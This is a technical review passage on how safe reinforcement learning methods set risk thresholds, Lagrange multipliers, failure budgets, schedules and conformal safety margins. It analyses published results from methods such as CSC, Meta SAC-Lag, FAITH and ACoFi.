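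*GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe reinforcement learning methods, compares a multiplier network with a single λ on the same underlying algorithm. Although the network allows finer control over risk, it tended to produce higher costs, especially for the simulated robots Swimmer and Ant. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines such a network with an augmented Lagrangian, which also penalizes the square of the excess. Stooke and colleagues note that a squared penalty damps oscillations much as their proportional term does.

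### The settings that remain

Designers still have to tune λ even when it is updated automatically. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that its initial value "strongly affects" the performance of three of their comparison methods, including SQRL. This was one reason they tuned it heavily, arriving at values from 10 to 5,000.

The starting value can matter this much when the step size is small. With η at 0.001 and ε at 0.25, an update lowers λ by at most 0.00025, so even 100,000 updates cannot lower it by more than 25. A multiplier that starts at 1,000 is practically a fixed penalty. If λ starts at 0, the agent may fail many times before the penalty becomes noticeable. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the software library's documentation, also warns that a large initial λ or step size can lead to low reward, and a small one to broken constraints.

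The right starting value for the multiplier also depends on how a method uses it. In *Meta SAC-Lag*, Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues (2024) tuned two Lagrangian methods on the same five tasks, with the same limits and the same dual update. One method subtracts the risk penalty in the policy's objective, and the other builds it into the estimate of future reward. In three of the tasks, the best initial multiplier for the first method was 100 times the best one for the second.

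*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* chooses the multiplier's upper limit and step size more systematically. Its agent adapts to a new task from the record of its recent experience, without retraining, and the multiplier λ keeps changing during deployment. For each environment, a fixed rule applied to some of the training tasks sets the upper limit for λ, and the step size equals that limit. The average multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of its limit. The rule removes guesswork, but someone still has to run the trials for every new environment.

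### Automatic updates against the best fixed multiplier

Spoor and colleagues measured how much an automatic update loses compared with the ideal λ, which had been an open question. They used eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In four, a simple robot moves through an area with hazards. In the other four, robots with legs or other joints run as fast as they can under a speed limit.

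For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers λ between 0.1 and 10 and recorded the return and cost at the end of training. Plotted together, these points trace the best return achievable at each level of cost. From these curves they picked the best fixed λ for a given cost limit, then compared it with the plain dual update and with a PI controller (PID without the derivative term). The cost limits per episode were 10 and 25 for the navigation tasks and 25 and 400 for the speed tasks. Each setting had ten runs of 35 million steps, for 2,480 runs in all.

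Neither automatic method was best in every case. The table uses their published averages and counts a method as best if it had the highest return among those that met the limit.

| | Best fixed λ | Plain dual update | PI controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost above the stricter limit | 2 of 8 tasks | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Average cost above the looser limit | 5 of 8 tasks | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
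| Best at the stricter limit | 1 task | 5 tasks | 2 tasks |
| Best at the looser limit | 1 task | 2 tasks | 4 tasks |

In the remaining case, a navigation task with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit. Some of the failures in the table were narrow, with the plain update averaging 25.5 in that task and 25.4 in another with the same limit. The PI controller exceeded the limit by much more in one navigation task, averaging 27.5 against a limit of 10.

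The best fixed λ ranked first only twice, although it was meant to represent the optimum. This is probably because of how it was chosen. Costs changed so sharply with λ, and varied so much between runs, that Spoor and colleagues smoothed the curves before reading values from them. In one task with a limit of 25, the chosen λ gave an average cost of only 4.75. The results therefore show how hard it is to bring the cost close to a limit with a constant penalty, even after 250 training runs per task.

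The results are limited evidence about PID control because the gains were so small. Both K_P and K_I were 0.0001, which Spoor and colleagues describe as the most common configuration. With these gains, an excess cost of 20 adds only 0.002 to λ through the proportional term, far too little to have a damping effect. The plain update, with its step size of 0.035, would move λ by 0.7 for the same excess. The PID controller therefore acted mostly as a slower integral controller than the plain update, which may explain why it so often exceeded the stricter limits.

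The curves also show that the return lost by tightening the cost limit depends on where the limit lies. In a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, lowering the limit reduces return a lot below about 25 and above about 300, but only a little in between. In the navigation task where all three methods failed, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 cut the plain update's average return from 22.8 to 6.6. Because a method can look good at one limit and poor at another, Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at several.

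All of these figures are averages over ten runs with a large spread, so a method that meets the limit on average can still break it in individual runs. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should therefore train with a stricter limit than the one they want. The main experiments also used only one learning algorithm, PPO. Early results with SAC, which SQRL and Recovery RL use, gave differently shaped curves.

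### Learning the limit itself

If results depend so much on the limit, one could let training adjust the limit as well. Meta SAC-Lag does this with a meta-gradient, which measures how a change in a setting would alter the policy after its next update. The method starts with ε at 1, which allows everything, and repeats four steps:

1. It updates λ with the current ε.
2. It updates the policy with the new λ.
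3. It draws a fresh batch of states and changes ε in the direction that increases λ · Q_C − Q_R for the updated policy, where Q_R is the estimated future reward.
4. It adjusts a setting called the entropy temperature, which controls how much the agent explores.

The objective in the third step is the policy's own objective with the sign reversed, apart from the exploration bonus. Honari and colleagues explain that ε should capture the policy's worst-case performance. Working through the first two steps shows what this means in practice. A higher ε lowers the next λ, which in turn moves the policy towards riskier actions. To a first approximation, the change in ε is therefore proportional to

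λ · |g_C|² − g_C · g_R,

where g_C and g_R are the directions in which the policy would have to change to increase risk and reward the fastest. The second term is large when more risk also brings more reward. So ε falls when the pull of reward towards risk is stronger than the current penalty, and rises when the penalty is stronger.

Honari and colleagues compared the method with an ordinary Lagrangian version that used a fixed ε, tuned between 0.4 and 0.6. Any violation ended the episode. The table gives the return and the share of episodes with a violation during learning.

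| Task | Fixed ε: return / violations | Learned ε: return / violations |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot under a speed limit | 956 / 42% | 813 / 49% |
| Closing a drawer while avoiding a marked area | 2.2 / 69% | 63.1 / 20% |
| Driving a car in a circle between walls | 11.7 / 10% | 13.8 / 31% |
| Pushing a box without toppling it | −6.6 / 66% | 7.5 / 0.4% |
| Turning an egg without dropping or crushing it | 129 / 21% | 115 / 11% |

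With the learned limit, the agent did better on both measures in two tasks and worse on both in one. In the car task it earned more reward but had three times as many violations, and in the egg task it earned less reward but had fewer violations. The gains can't all be credited to ε, because the method also learns how much to explore. In the box task, the rival method that builds risk into its reward estimate came close to the learned limit's results with a fixed ε when it tuned its exploration in a similar way. The rival method's return was 7.6, and it had violations in 0.7% of episodes.

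The fixed limits were also weak baselines. All five tasks used a γ_risk of 0.6, so the scores along a failing episode add up to at most 1.5. Under the same assumptions as before, any policy that lasts four steps or more has a mean score below 0.4. The fixed limits would then rarely bind, and λ would mostly decrease from its starting value.

Honari and colleagues also trained a physical robot arm to pour coffee into a cup, counting spills and collisions as violations. The arm learned the task without a reward designed to encourage smooth movement, and its results were comparable to those of agents trained in simulation. The method automated two settings, but the most awkward one, the initial λ, still had to be set by hand and ranged from 10 to 1,000 in the simulated tasks.

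A learned ε no longer reflects how much risk the user will accept. The objective does not include the user's tolerance, and the final violation rates ran from 0.4% to 49%. The formula above also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten makes g_R ten times larger, so at the same λ the method could tighten a limit it would otherwise have loosened. A user who can accept failure in 5% of episodes has to state that number outside the learning loop and check the result against it.

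### A veto and a penalty together

SQRL uses both a veto and a penalty. The veto stops the occasional very dangerous action that a limit on the mean lets through, and the penalty makes resampling more likely to find an action that passes. However, both rely on the same critic, so an action the critic wrongly scores as safe gets past both.

SQRL also uses the same ε as the veto threshold and as the penalty's limit on the mean score. λ rises only when proposals score above ε on average, so it can fall even while the veto rejects many of them. For example, if ε is 0.1, rejected actions score 0.2 and accepted ones score 0.05, λ rises only if the veto rejects more than a third of proposals. A penalty meant to make vetoes rare would need a lower limit than the veto.

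The experiments do not show how much the veto and the penalty each contribute to safety. In their main ablation, Srinivasan and colleagues removed the whole safety critic, which eliminated both the veto and the penalty, so the drop in safety could come from losing either. One of their comparison methods has a penalty based on the critic's score and no veto, but it applies the penalty to the estimate of future reward instead of the policy's objective, so comparing it with SQRL does not isolate the veto's effect.

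The lava-pit test has the same problem. With that task's discount of 0.65, the scores along a failing episode add up to at most 1.86. A policy that fell into the lava on its tenth step every time would satisfy a limit of 0.2 on the mean score but violate a limit of 0.05. When Srinivasan and colleagues lowered ε to 0.05, they may therefore have activated a previously inactive penalty. The agent's detour could be a response to that penalty as easily as to the stricter veto.

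Thananjeyan and colleagues come closer to a clean comparison, since they ran the penalty both with and without the veto. But they used the same initial λ for both versions, and a value that suits the penalty alone may be too high when a veto is added. Their comparison also lacks a version with the veto and resampling but no penalty. Recovery RL has a veto and no penalty, but it replaces resampling with a separate recovery policy. A full test would need four versions (no penalty or veto, each alone, and both), with λ tuned separately for the two that include the penalty. The Uncertain Safety Critic also combines a veto with a multiplier, so the same question applies to its results.

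## Thresholds that follow a failure budget or a schedule

Choosing an acceptable number of failed episodes is usually easier than choosing an acceptable critic score. In CSC (Bharadhwaj et al., 2020), the designer therefore sets a failure budget χ, and the method calculates the veto threshold ε from it. Other methods tighten or loosen a limit on a schedule, and some train one policy for many limits so that the user can choose a limit later.

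### A threshold calculated from recent failures

CSC recalculates its threshold after every epoch, a batch of episodes between two rounds of training:

ε = (1 − γ) · (χ − average failures per episode in the last epoch)

If the discount γ is 0.99, χ is 0.03 and 2% of the last epoch's episodes had failures, then ε is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001.

The rule comes from a limit on how often the next policy will fail. To a first approximation, its failure rate is the old policy's rate plus 1/(1 − γ) times the average extra risk per action. The extra risk of an action is its score minus the average score of the old policy's actions in the same state. To keep the total within χ, the extra risk can be at most (1 − γ) · (χ − old failure rate). The factor 1 − γ spreads the unused part of the budget over 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps here.

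However, the veto compares ε with the action's whole score. This is safe, because the whole score is never lower than the extra risk, but it is much stricter than the derivation requires. In a state where every action has a risk of 0.02, no action adds any risk, so a veto on the extra risk would accept them all. The veto on the whole score rejects them all, because each one scores 200 times the threshold.

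With χ at 0.03, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Failure rate in the last epoch | ε |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0003 |
| 1% | 0.0002 |
| 2% | 0.0001 |
| 3% | 0 |
| 10% | −0.0007 |

Even the highest of these is less than a hundredth of the lowest fixed threshold in Recovery RL. Such values would make sense if the critic were exact. At a discount of 0.99, an action that an exact critic scores at 0.0001 has at most a 1.5% chance of leading to failure within one of CSC's 500-step episodes. But a neural network's estimate can easily be off by 0.01, and CSC trains its critic to overestimate risk, so few actions are likely to score this low.

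The rule is a proportional controller, since it reacts only to the current gap between the budget and the failure rate. The threshold reaches zero when the failure rate reaches χ, so an agent that uses its whole budget has no room left to act. If a task needs an ε of at least 0.00015, the failure rate has to stay at or below 1.5%, half the budget.

The algorithm initially sets the average failure rate to χ, so ε is zero in the first epoch. If the agent then fails at a rate above χ, ε becomes negative and the agent executes the lowest-risk sample at every step. Further failures lower ε but cannot make the veto stricter.

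The rule also depends on a noisy measurement of the failure rate. Suppose the true rate is 2%, which is within the budget, and each epoch has ten episodes. In 82% of epochs the agent doesn't fail, and ε is at its maximum of 0.0003. A single failure gives a measured rate of 10% and an ε of −0.0007. The threshold therefore jumps between its loosest setting and a complete veto even though the policy's risk hasn't changed. With 100 episodes per epoch, ε would still be zero or negative in about a third of epochs.

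Anyone reproducing CSC should also check how the code computes the failure rate. The pseudocode labels it an average but shows a sum over the epoch's episodes. With a sum, a single failure would make ε about −0.0097, however many episodes the epoch contains.

### Which sample CSC executes

In CSC's pseudocode, the agent executes the first action that passes the veto, but in the main text it executes the lowest-scoring of 100 sampled actions, so ε doesn't affect the choice.

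The appendix supports the pseudocode. It limits the pseudocode's sampling line to 100 iterations so that a very pessimistic critic cannot stall the program. This suggests that the agent takes the first action that passes, and takes the lowest-scoring one only after 100 rejections. But the paper does not specify which version produced its results.

The two versions differ only when some action passes the threshold ε. Suppose ε is 0.0003, the first sampled action is a step forward that scores 0.0002, and a later one is standing still, which scores 0.00001. The agent steps forward under the pseudocode but stands still under the main text, to avoid an extra risk of about 0.02 percentage points. In both versions, the agent takes the lowest-scoring sample if no action passes, which may happen often with thresholds this low.

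If the agent always took the lowest-scoring of 100 samples, χ could influence it only through the penalty in the policy's objective, so CSC's experiments with different budgets would provide no evidence about the veto.

In both versions, the fallback weakens the safety guarantee. The proof assumes that every executed action scored at most ε, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the cap on resampling breaks the guarantee early in training. The problem can return later, in the epochs when the agent most needs protection, because the assumption fails whenever measured failures reach the budget and make ε zero or negative.

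### A budget that shrinks over time

With a fixed χ, the total number of allowed failures grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that the total can grow more slowly if the budget shrinks as training goes on. In their theorem, the budget at update t is

χ_t = C / √t,

where C is a constant, and the agent runs one episode after each update. The total number of failures then grows at most in proportion to the square root of the amount of experience, so four times as much experience brings at most about twice as many failures.

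The next table compares this schedule (C = 0.3) with a fixed budget of 0.03. It includes only the failures the budgets allow, not the theorem's other terms.

| Episodes so far | Shrinking χ at this point | Total allowed, shrinking χ | Total allowed, fixed χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 6 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 60 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 600 | 30,000 |

The proof adds up a bound on each policy's failure rate:

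1. The rate is at most χ_t, plus an error from estimating failures with limited data, plus a term for how far the policy moved in the last update, minus a term for the critic's overestimation of risk.
2. Over k episodes, the budgets add up to about 2C√k.
3. The estimation error for each pair of state and action shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. Over T time steps, these errors add up to at most a constant times √(|S||A|T), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.
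4. If the critic overestimates risk by enough, this cancels the term for the policy's movement, and only the two square-root terms remain.

The critic cannot overestimate risk by the required amount with the settings in the experiments. With γ at 0.99, a policy change δ of 0.01 per update and the worst-case value that Bharadhwaj and colleagues use for an unknown quantity, it would have to overestimate the extra risk by at least 28 on average, but its scores cannot exceed 1. The theorem also uses the number of states and actions, which is infinite for the robots in the experiments because their positions and movements are continuous.

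A shrinking budget also has to be achievable. If even the safest policy for a task fails in 1% of episodes, total failures will grow in proportion to the number of episodes under any schedule. CSC's veto would make it harder to find a safer policy, because ε shrinks along with χ and could be at most 0.00003 at the 10,000th episode in the example.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues used a fixed χ of 0.03 for their main comparison and varied χ only between training runs, so they did not test such a schedule.

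### Tighten or loosen?

The 1/√t schedule tightens the limit over time, but a schedule can also loosen it. Researchers have justified both by pointing out that a new critic is unreliable. If the critic mainly overestimates the risk of safe actions, a loose limit at the start keeps it from blocking exploration. If it misses dangerous actions, a strict limit at the start gives some protection until the critic improves.

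Suppose the final limit is a 5% failure rate and training takes 1,000 episodes. A limit that falls in a straight line from 10% to 5% allows 75 failures, and one that rises in a straight line from 0% to 5% allows 25. If the agent fails as often as the limit allows, the critic receives about 44 examples of failure in the first half of training under the falling limit and about 6 under the rising one.

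The falling limit therefore suits a simulator, where early failures do little harm and give the critic examples. But the agent exceeds the final limit throughout the schedule, which may be unacceptable on a physical robot. The rising limit never allows more failures than the final limit, but the critic may see too few violations to learn which situations are dangerous. Recorded violations can supply the missing examples before training starts.

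Under a falling limit, the task policy may have to unlearn risky behavior that earned a high reward, while under a rising limit it may settle into cautious behavior early and explore little when the limit loosens.

### Schedules that start loose

The simplest published schedule is a straight line. *Safety Modulation* (2025) multiplies the intended cost limit d by a factor η greater than 1 at the start, then reduces the factor to 1 over a chosen number of epochs:

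d′ = (η − (η − 1) · min(e, e_max) / e_max) · d,

where e is the current epoch and e_max is the length of the schedule. With η at 2, e_max at 100 and a d of 25 per episode, the limit is 50 at the start, 37.5 at epoch 50 and 25 from epoch 100 onwards. On average, this allows 12.5 more cost per episode than the intended limit during the first 100 epochs. The paper's reasons are that inaccurate cost estimates would otherwise penalise the policy too heavily and that the policy might settle in a safe region before it has explored enough.

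*Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) tightens its limit in stages, each starting from the policy learned in the previous one. The first stage has no limit on the system's states. The second sets a tolerance ξ based on how well the first policy respected the intended limit. The tolerance then falls in equal steps to zero. With six stages and a ξ of 0.8, the tolerances from the second stage on are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Because the first stage ignores the limit, this design is suitable only where violations do no harm.

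Both schedules need a starting value, and a poor choice can defeat their purpose. If the untrained agent incurs a cost of 100 per episode, an initial limit of 50 still requires a large, sudden reduction. In their Lagrangian method based on disturbance rejection, Zhang and colleagues start from the agent's current cost and the rate at which that cost is changing. The temporary limit then moves towards the intended one along a critically damped curve, which is fast but doesn't overshoot. The parameter c_r controls the speed.

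For a standard curve of this kind that starts at 100 with zero slope, with an intended limit of 25 and a c_r of 0.1 per update, the temporary limit is about 80 after 10 updates, 55 after 20 and 28 after 50. The agent's cost equals the temporary limit at the start, so the dual update does not add a large excess to the multiplier λ. Zhang and colleagues introduced the curve because imposing the final limit immediately led to sharp early rises in cost and swings in λ. The gap between cost and limit stays small only if the policy improves about as fast as the curve falls. If learning stalls, the limit keeps tightening and the excess grows.

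A schedule can avoid this by basing each budget on the agent's current performance. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) describes a method that picks the budget closest to the final one that still gives the agent enough reward to learn from. An agent that finishes a task within the final budget only once in 1,000 attempts, for instance, gets almost no information about how to improve, so the method picks a looser budget and tightens it as the agent gets better. A setting β determines how much reward is enough. With β at 0, the method uses the final budget from the beginning.

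The paper applies this rule to language models to shorten their step-by-step reasoning. Going over budget there uses some extra computation. But with a safety critic, the same rule would let an agent that makes no progress keep a loose safety limit indefinitely.

### Schedules that start strict

One of the comparison methods in Recovery RL, risk-sensitive policy optimization (RSPO), starts with a heavy penalty and gradually removes it. Thananjeyan and colleagues intend this to make the agent satisfy the constraint first and give the task more priority later. The penalty weight λ starts at twice the best initial value they found for their ordinary Lagrangian method and falls linearly to zero over all training episodes.

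| Task | Tuned λ for the Lagrangian method | RSPO's λ: start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 5,000 | 10,000 → 0 |
| Navigation 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 → 0 |
| Maze | 100 | 200 → 0 |
| Block task | 50 | 100 → 0 |
| Block task, moving obstacle | 20 | 40 → 0 |
| Maze from camera images | 10 | 20 → 0 |

RSPO's schedule changes the penalty and leaves ε fixed. The value of ε does not affect the resulting agent, because in a Lagrangian method ε affects the policy only through λ, and RSPO's schedule sets λ in advance.

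Halfway through training, λ equals the tuned value, and by the last episode the penalty is gone. RSPO has no veto either, so only the reward lost when a violation ends the episode then discourages risky actions. A schedule that stopped at a positive λ would avoid this.

Recovery RL had a better ratio of successes to violations than RSPO in every simulated task, but this is weak evidence against starting strict because the two methods also differ in the veto and the recovery policy. Comparing RSPO with the ordinary Lagrangian method comes closer to isolating the effect of the schedule, though that method adjusts λ in response to the critic's scores and RSPO does not. Isolating the effect would require comparing the falling λ with a constant λ with the same average, and with a rising one.

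The experiment also avoided the main drawback of a strict start, which is that a cautious agent can leave the critic without examples of violations. Its critic had already learned from recorded violations. CSC also starts strictly, with ε at zero, but it doesn't need recorded data because its untrained critic fails to prevent early violations, which then serve as examples.

Simmer, a method from *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), combines a timetable with feedback. The designer supplies a reference budget for each epoch. If the reference rises, the schedule runs from strict to loose. A PI controller then adjusts the budget that the agent actually trains with:

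1. The agent trains for one epoch with the current budget.
2. The method calculates a safety statistic from how the episodes ended and subtracts it from the reference. The result is the error.
3. It smooths the error by mixing it with errors from previous epochs, so that one unusual epoch has less effect.
4. It adds a proportional term and an integral term, the latter summed over a limited number of recent epochs.
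5. It limits the resulting change to a maximum size and applies it to the budget.

Suppose the statistic is the average cost, the reference and the training budget are both 10, and the agent incurs a cost of 16. The error is 10 − 16 = −6. With a proportional setting of 0.5, no smoothing and no integral term, the controller computes a change of −3. If the largest allowed change is 2, the next training budget is 8. The agent trains under a stricter limit than the reference until its measured cost comes down.

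The maximum step prevents sudden changes in the policy's limit. But while it holds back a correction, errors keep adding up in the integral term, and the controller may later overcorrect. Simmer therefore includes an anti-windup term, which feeds the applied change minus the requested change back into the next calculation. After the step above, this difference is −2 − (−3), or 1, which makes the next requested cut smaller.

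### A safety weight that rises during training

FAITH keeps its rule for accepting an action, that the score plus a margin is at most zero, but raises a safety weight during training. In this method, Zhang and colleagues train a neural network, called a filter, that takes the task policy's proposed action and outputs a corrected one. The filter learns to minimise

(size of the correction)² + λ · max(0, score of the corrected action + margin).

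The weight λ is part of the filter's objective, while the task policy optimizes only reward. At first, the filter barely changes proposed actions. As λ then increases to its maximum, λ_max, the filter increasingly prioritizes safety.

Suppose an action is a single number, the task policy proposes 1, and the critic accepts anything up to 0.5, with a penalty that rises by 1 for each unit above that. The best correction gives an action of 0.9 when the weight λ is 0.2, 0.7 when λ is 0.6, and 0.5 when λ is 1. In this example, any weight even slightly below 1 leaves the action above 0.5, where the critic rejects it, and raising the weight beyond 1 has no further effect.

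If no action is acceptable, a higher λ moves the filter's output closer to the least harmful action. Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal filter's action scores at most D² / λ above the minimum, where D is the greatest distance between any two actions. For actions between −1 and 1, a λ of 100 brings the score within 0.04 of the minimum.

The experiments tested different values of λ_max in two simulated tasks, with three training runs per method. In the first, a point accelerates left or right and must stay within one unit of the centre, although the reward is highest outside that range. In the second, a car drives in a circle. The table gives the share of safe episodes and the return.

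| Final weight | Point: safe / return | Car: safe / return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 · λ_max | 0.01% / −208.23 | 95.31% / 18.98 |
| 0.5 · λ_max | 99.99% / −220.45 | 99.48% / 18.50 |
| λ_max | 100% / −220.64 | 100% / 19.20 |
| 2 · λ_max | 100% / −221.42 | 100% / 17.92 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the results as robust to moderate changes, which is true between half and twice the chosen weight. But safety in the point task collapses when the weight is cut from half to a quarter of its chosen value. The simple case above suggests that this happens because the reward draws the point to the boundary in nearly every episode, so a correction that stops slightly short leads to a violation each time. The car's reward may push it to the boundary less consistently, which would explain the smaller drop in safety.

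These tests concern only the final weight. Zhang and colleagues do not compare the rising λ with one set to its maximum from the start, so the benefit of raising it gradually remains untested.

A related problem is that a filter that works well stops producing examples of danger. FAITH keeps old unsafe transitions in a large store and sometimes lets a backup policy, trained to minimise harm, control the agent to collect more varied data. Replacing the backup policy's data with more data from the filtered task policy lowered the average share of safe episodes from 100% to 84% in the point task and to 98% in the car task. The spread in the point task was 28 percentage points, so some runs did much worse than others. A schedule that tightens over time needs a similar store for the critic to keep benefiting from early failures.

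### Policies that take the limit as an input

A designer can change a veto threshold after training, but the critic and the task policy learned under the old one. If the new threshold is looser, the agent's later actions will be riskier than those the critic learned from, so the critic will underestimate the risk. A limit-conditioned policy avoids this mismatch by taking the limit as an input along with the state. It trains under many limits, and the user can then choose one for each episode.

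*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for an agent that adapts to new tasks from its recent experience. The policy takes as input the cost-to-go, which starts each episode at the chosen budget. Training uses a single multiplier for all episodes, because a separate one for each would require a fixed number of episodes. The penalty applies only to episodes that exceed their budget, since penalising all episodes equally would make the agent too cautious in those that already meet the limit.

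Giving the agent its budget as an input is useful only if the training data show the budget's effect. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* trains its agent to imitate records of another agent's learning. If every record uses the largest budget, the costs still vary from task to task, but no record shows how to behave when the budget is small from the start. The paper therefore draws a budget for each record uniformly at random from a chosen range and resets the budget to that value at the start of every episode.

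In the records, each step's label is the remaining budget, not the cost that followed. If 10 units remain and the agent then spends only 3, the label is 10. The policy can therefore learn how to act when it may spend up to 10, which is how a user would normally understand a limit.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) vetoes actions based on the remaining budget. For any given amount left, it estimates from recorded data which states allow the agent to finish safely, then rules out actions that would lead to other states. For example, suppose an action and everything after it will use at least 2.5 of the budget, even if the agent behaves as carefully as possible. With a budget of 5 and nothing used, the agent may take that action. Once it has used 3, only 2 remains, so the same action in the same state is vetoed. The designer sets one budget per episode, and the limit on each action follows from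 what remains. Because the method estimates safety separately from reward, it needs no Lagrange multiplier.

Subtracting incurred costs from the budget works when they accumulate, as with contacts with a wall, but it doesn't carry over directly to a failure that ends the episode. With a failure budget χ of 0.03, a single fall has a cost of 1, over 30 times the budget. The agent incurs no cost before it falls, so its remaining budget stays at 0.03 until then, however many risks it takes. To limit the probability of a fall, the agent would have to subtract the estimated risk of each action instead, so any error in the critic's scores would also make the remaining budget wrong.

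## Thresholds corrected by the critic's observed errors

One step after scoring an action, the agent can check the score against the critic's estimate at the next state, which shows whether the score was too optimistic. Conformal methods collect these errors and require a wider safety margin while the errors are large. They get a new measurement at every step, whereas a rule based on a failure budget has to wait for failures.

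### From past errors to a margin

Conformal prediction turns a predictor's past errors into a margin that should cover the next error at a chosen rate. The designer sets a miscoverage rate α, the share of errors that may exceed the margin. If α is 0.1 and there are 99 recorded errors, the margin is the 90th smallest. If the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the recorded ones, it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 and therefore within the margin. This works for any predictor, although a poor one gets a wide margin.

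The argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Errors along a trajectory don't meet this condition, because each state follows from the one before and large errors tend to come in runs. If a car's 99 recorded errors came from a dry road, the margin could fail at every step on ice. Changing the veto threshold causes a further problem because it changes which states the agent visits, and the recorded errors came from other states.

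Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed the need for exchangeability by letting the working rate α_t change after every prediction:

α_{t+1} = α_t + η · (α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. The margin is just wide enough to contain a share 1 − α_t of past errors, so a lower α_t gives a wider margin. With a target α of 0.1 and an η of 0.05, one miss lowers α_t by 0.045. Each step without a miss raises it by 0.005, so nine such steps restore it. The value of α_t therefore settles only when about one step in ten is a miss. Like the dual update for λ, the rule keeps a running total of the differences between the results and a target.

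If α_t falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite and the next error can't exceed it. This stops α_t from falling further, which limits the total number of misses, whatever caused them.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock-market volatility with a target of 90% coverage. They looked at twelve stocks and presented results for the four on which a fixed rate clearly failed. For these four, the adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows varied no more than chance would explain, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Each window contains about 500 predictions, though, and a robot may finish its task in fewer steps.

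### How ACoFi decides

Huriot and colleagues apply this rule to a safety critic in Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), published in April 2026. Their critic estimates the smallest signed safety margin still to come, so a high score means safety. After each action, the method goes through these steps:

1. It observes the new state and computes the value that the critic's last score should have matched, R = (1 − γ_risk) · l + γ_risk · min(l, V′). Here l is the safety margin in the state where the agent acted, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and V′ is the highest score of any action in the new state.
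2. It records the error max(Q − R, 0), where Q is the score of the executed action. Only overestimates of safety count.
3. It lowers α_t if this error exceeded the current margin q, and raises α_t slightly otherwise.
4. It calculates a new q from all the errors recorded so far.
5. It scores the task policy's next proposal and executes it if Q ≥ q + γ_risk · ε + (1 − γ_risk) · l, with l now measured in the new state. Otherwise, a learned safe policy takes over and picks the action with the highest score.

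The test in the last step follows from the definition of R. If the margin q covers the error, R is at least Q − q. R is also at most (1 − γ_risk) · l + γ_risk · V′. An action that passes the test must therefore lead to a state where V′ is at least ε, so the critic still rates some action there as safe.

With ε at 0.1, l at 2, and γ_risk at 0.98, the value Huriot and colleagues used, a proposal needs a score of at least 0.138 when q is 0. If recent overestimates raise q to 0.3, the minimum rises to 0.438, so a proposal that scores 0.4 no longer passes.

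The margin can also become infinite, in which case the safe policy acts regardless of the proposal's score. This happens at the start, when there are too few recorded errors to estimate a high quantile, and after repeated misses. For example, if α_t is 0.1, η is 0.05 and there are fewer than 99 recorded errors, two misses in a row make the margin infinite.

### Results in simulation

Huriot and colleagues compared ACoFi with a fixed threshold and with the task policy alone. The first test used a Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car had to reach a goal five times on a map with two obstacles, and its task policy did not take the obstacles into account. In some runs, random disturbances changed the speed, the steering or both, although the critic was trained without them. The target α was 0.2, η was 0.05 and ε was 0.1.

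In these experiments, an unsafe step is one where the critic's own value for the state is too low, whether or not the car hits anything. The table lists these as low-value steps and gives averages over 16 runs of roughly 600 steps each.

| Disturbance | Task policy alone: low-value steps | Fixed threshold: low-value steps / steps under safe policy | ACoFi: low-value steps / steps under safe policy |
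|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 / 10.2 | 0.0 / 22.3 |
| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 / 18.4 | 1.7 / 25.7 |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 / 13.9 | 2.0 / 22.2 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 / 18.2 | 2.4 / 25.7 |

The car reached all five goals in every run, so the extra caution did little harm here. ACoFi had fewer low-value steps than the fixed threshold in all four conditions. The reduction was 65% when the steering varied but only 29% when both disturbances were present, so the table only partly supports Huriot and colleagues' description of the advantage as especially large under unfamiliar conditions.

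The second test, SafetyCarGoal2, is harder. A car has to use camera images to reach a goal while avoiding fixed hazards and movable cubes, and a new goal appears each time it succeeds. Huriot and colleagues ran each setting 25 times for 1,000 steps, with ε set to 0.01.

| Method | Low-value steps | Steps under safe policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 287.2 | none | 5.92 |
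| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.4 | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.3 | 40.2 | 420.1 | 0.92 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

ACoFi used the safe policy about as often as the fixed threshold did but had far fewer low-value steps, which suggests it intervened at better moments. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 cut the low-value steps by another 63%. Its effect on goals reached is unclear, because each ACoFi setting reached only 20 to 33 goals over all its runs and the counts did not rise or fall consistently with α. Adding any filter had a much larger effect than changing α, with goals falling by about 80% even under the fixed threshold.

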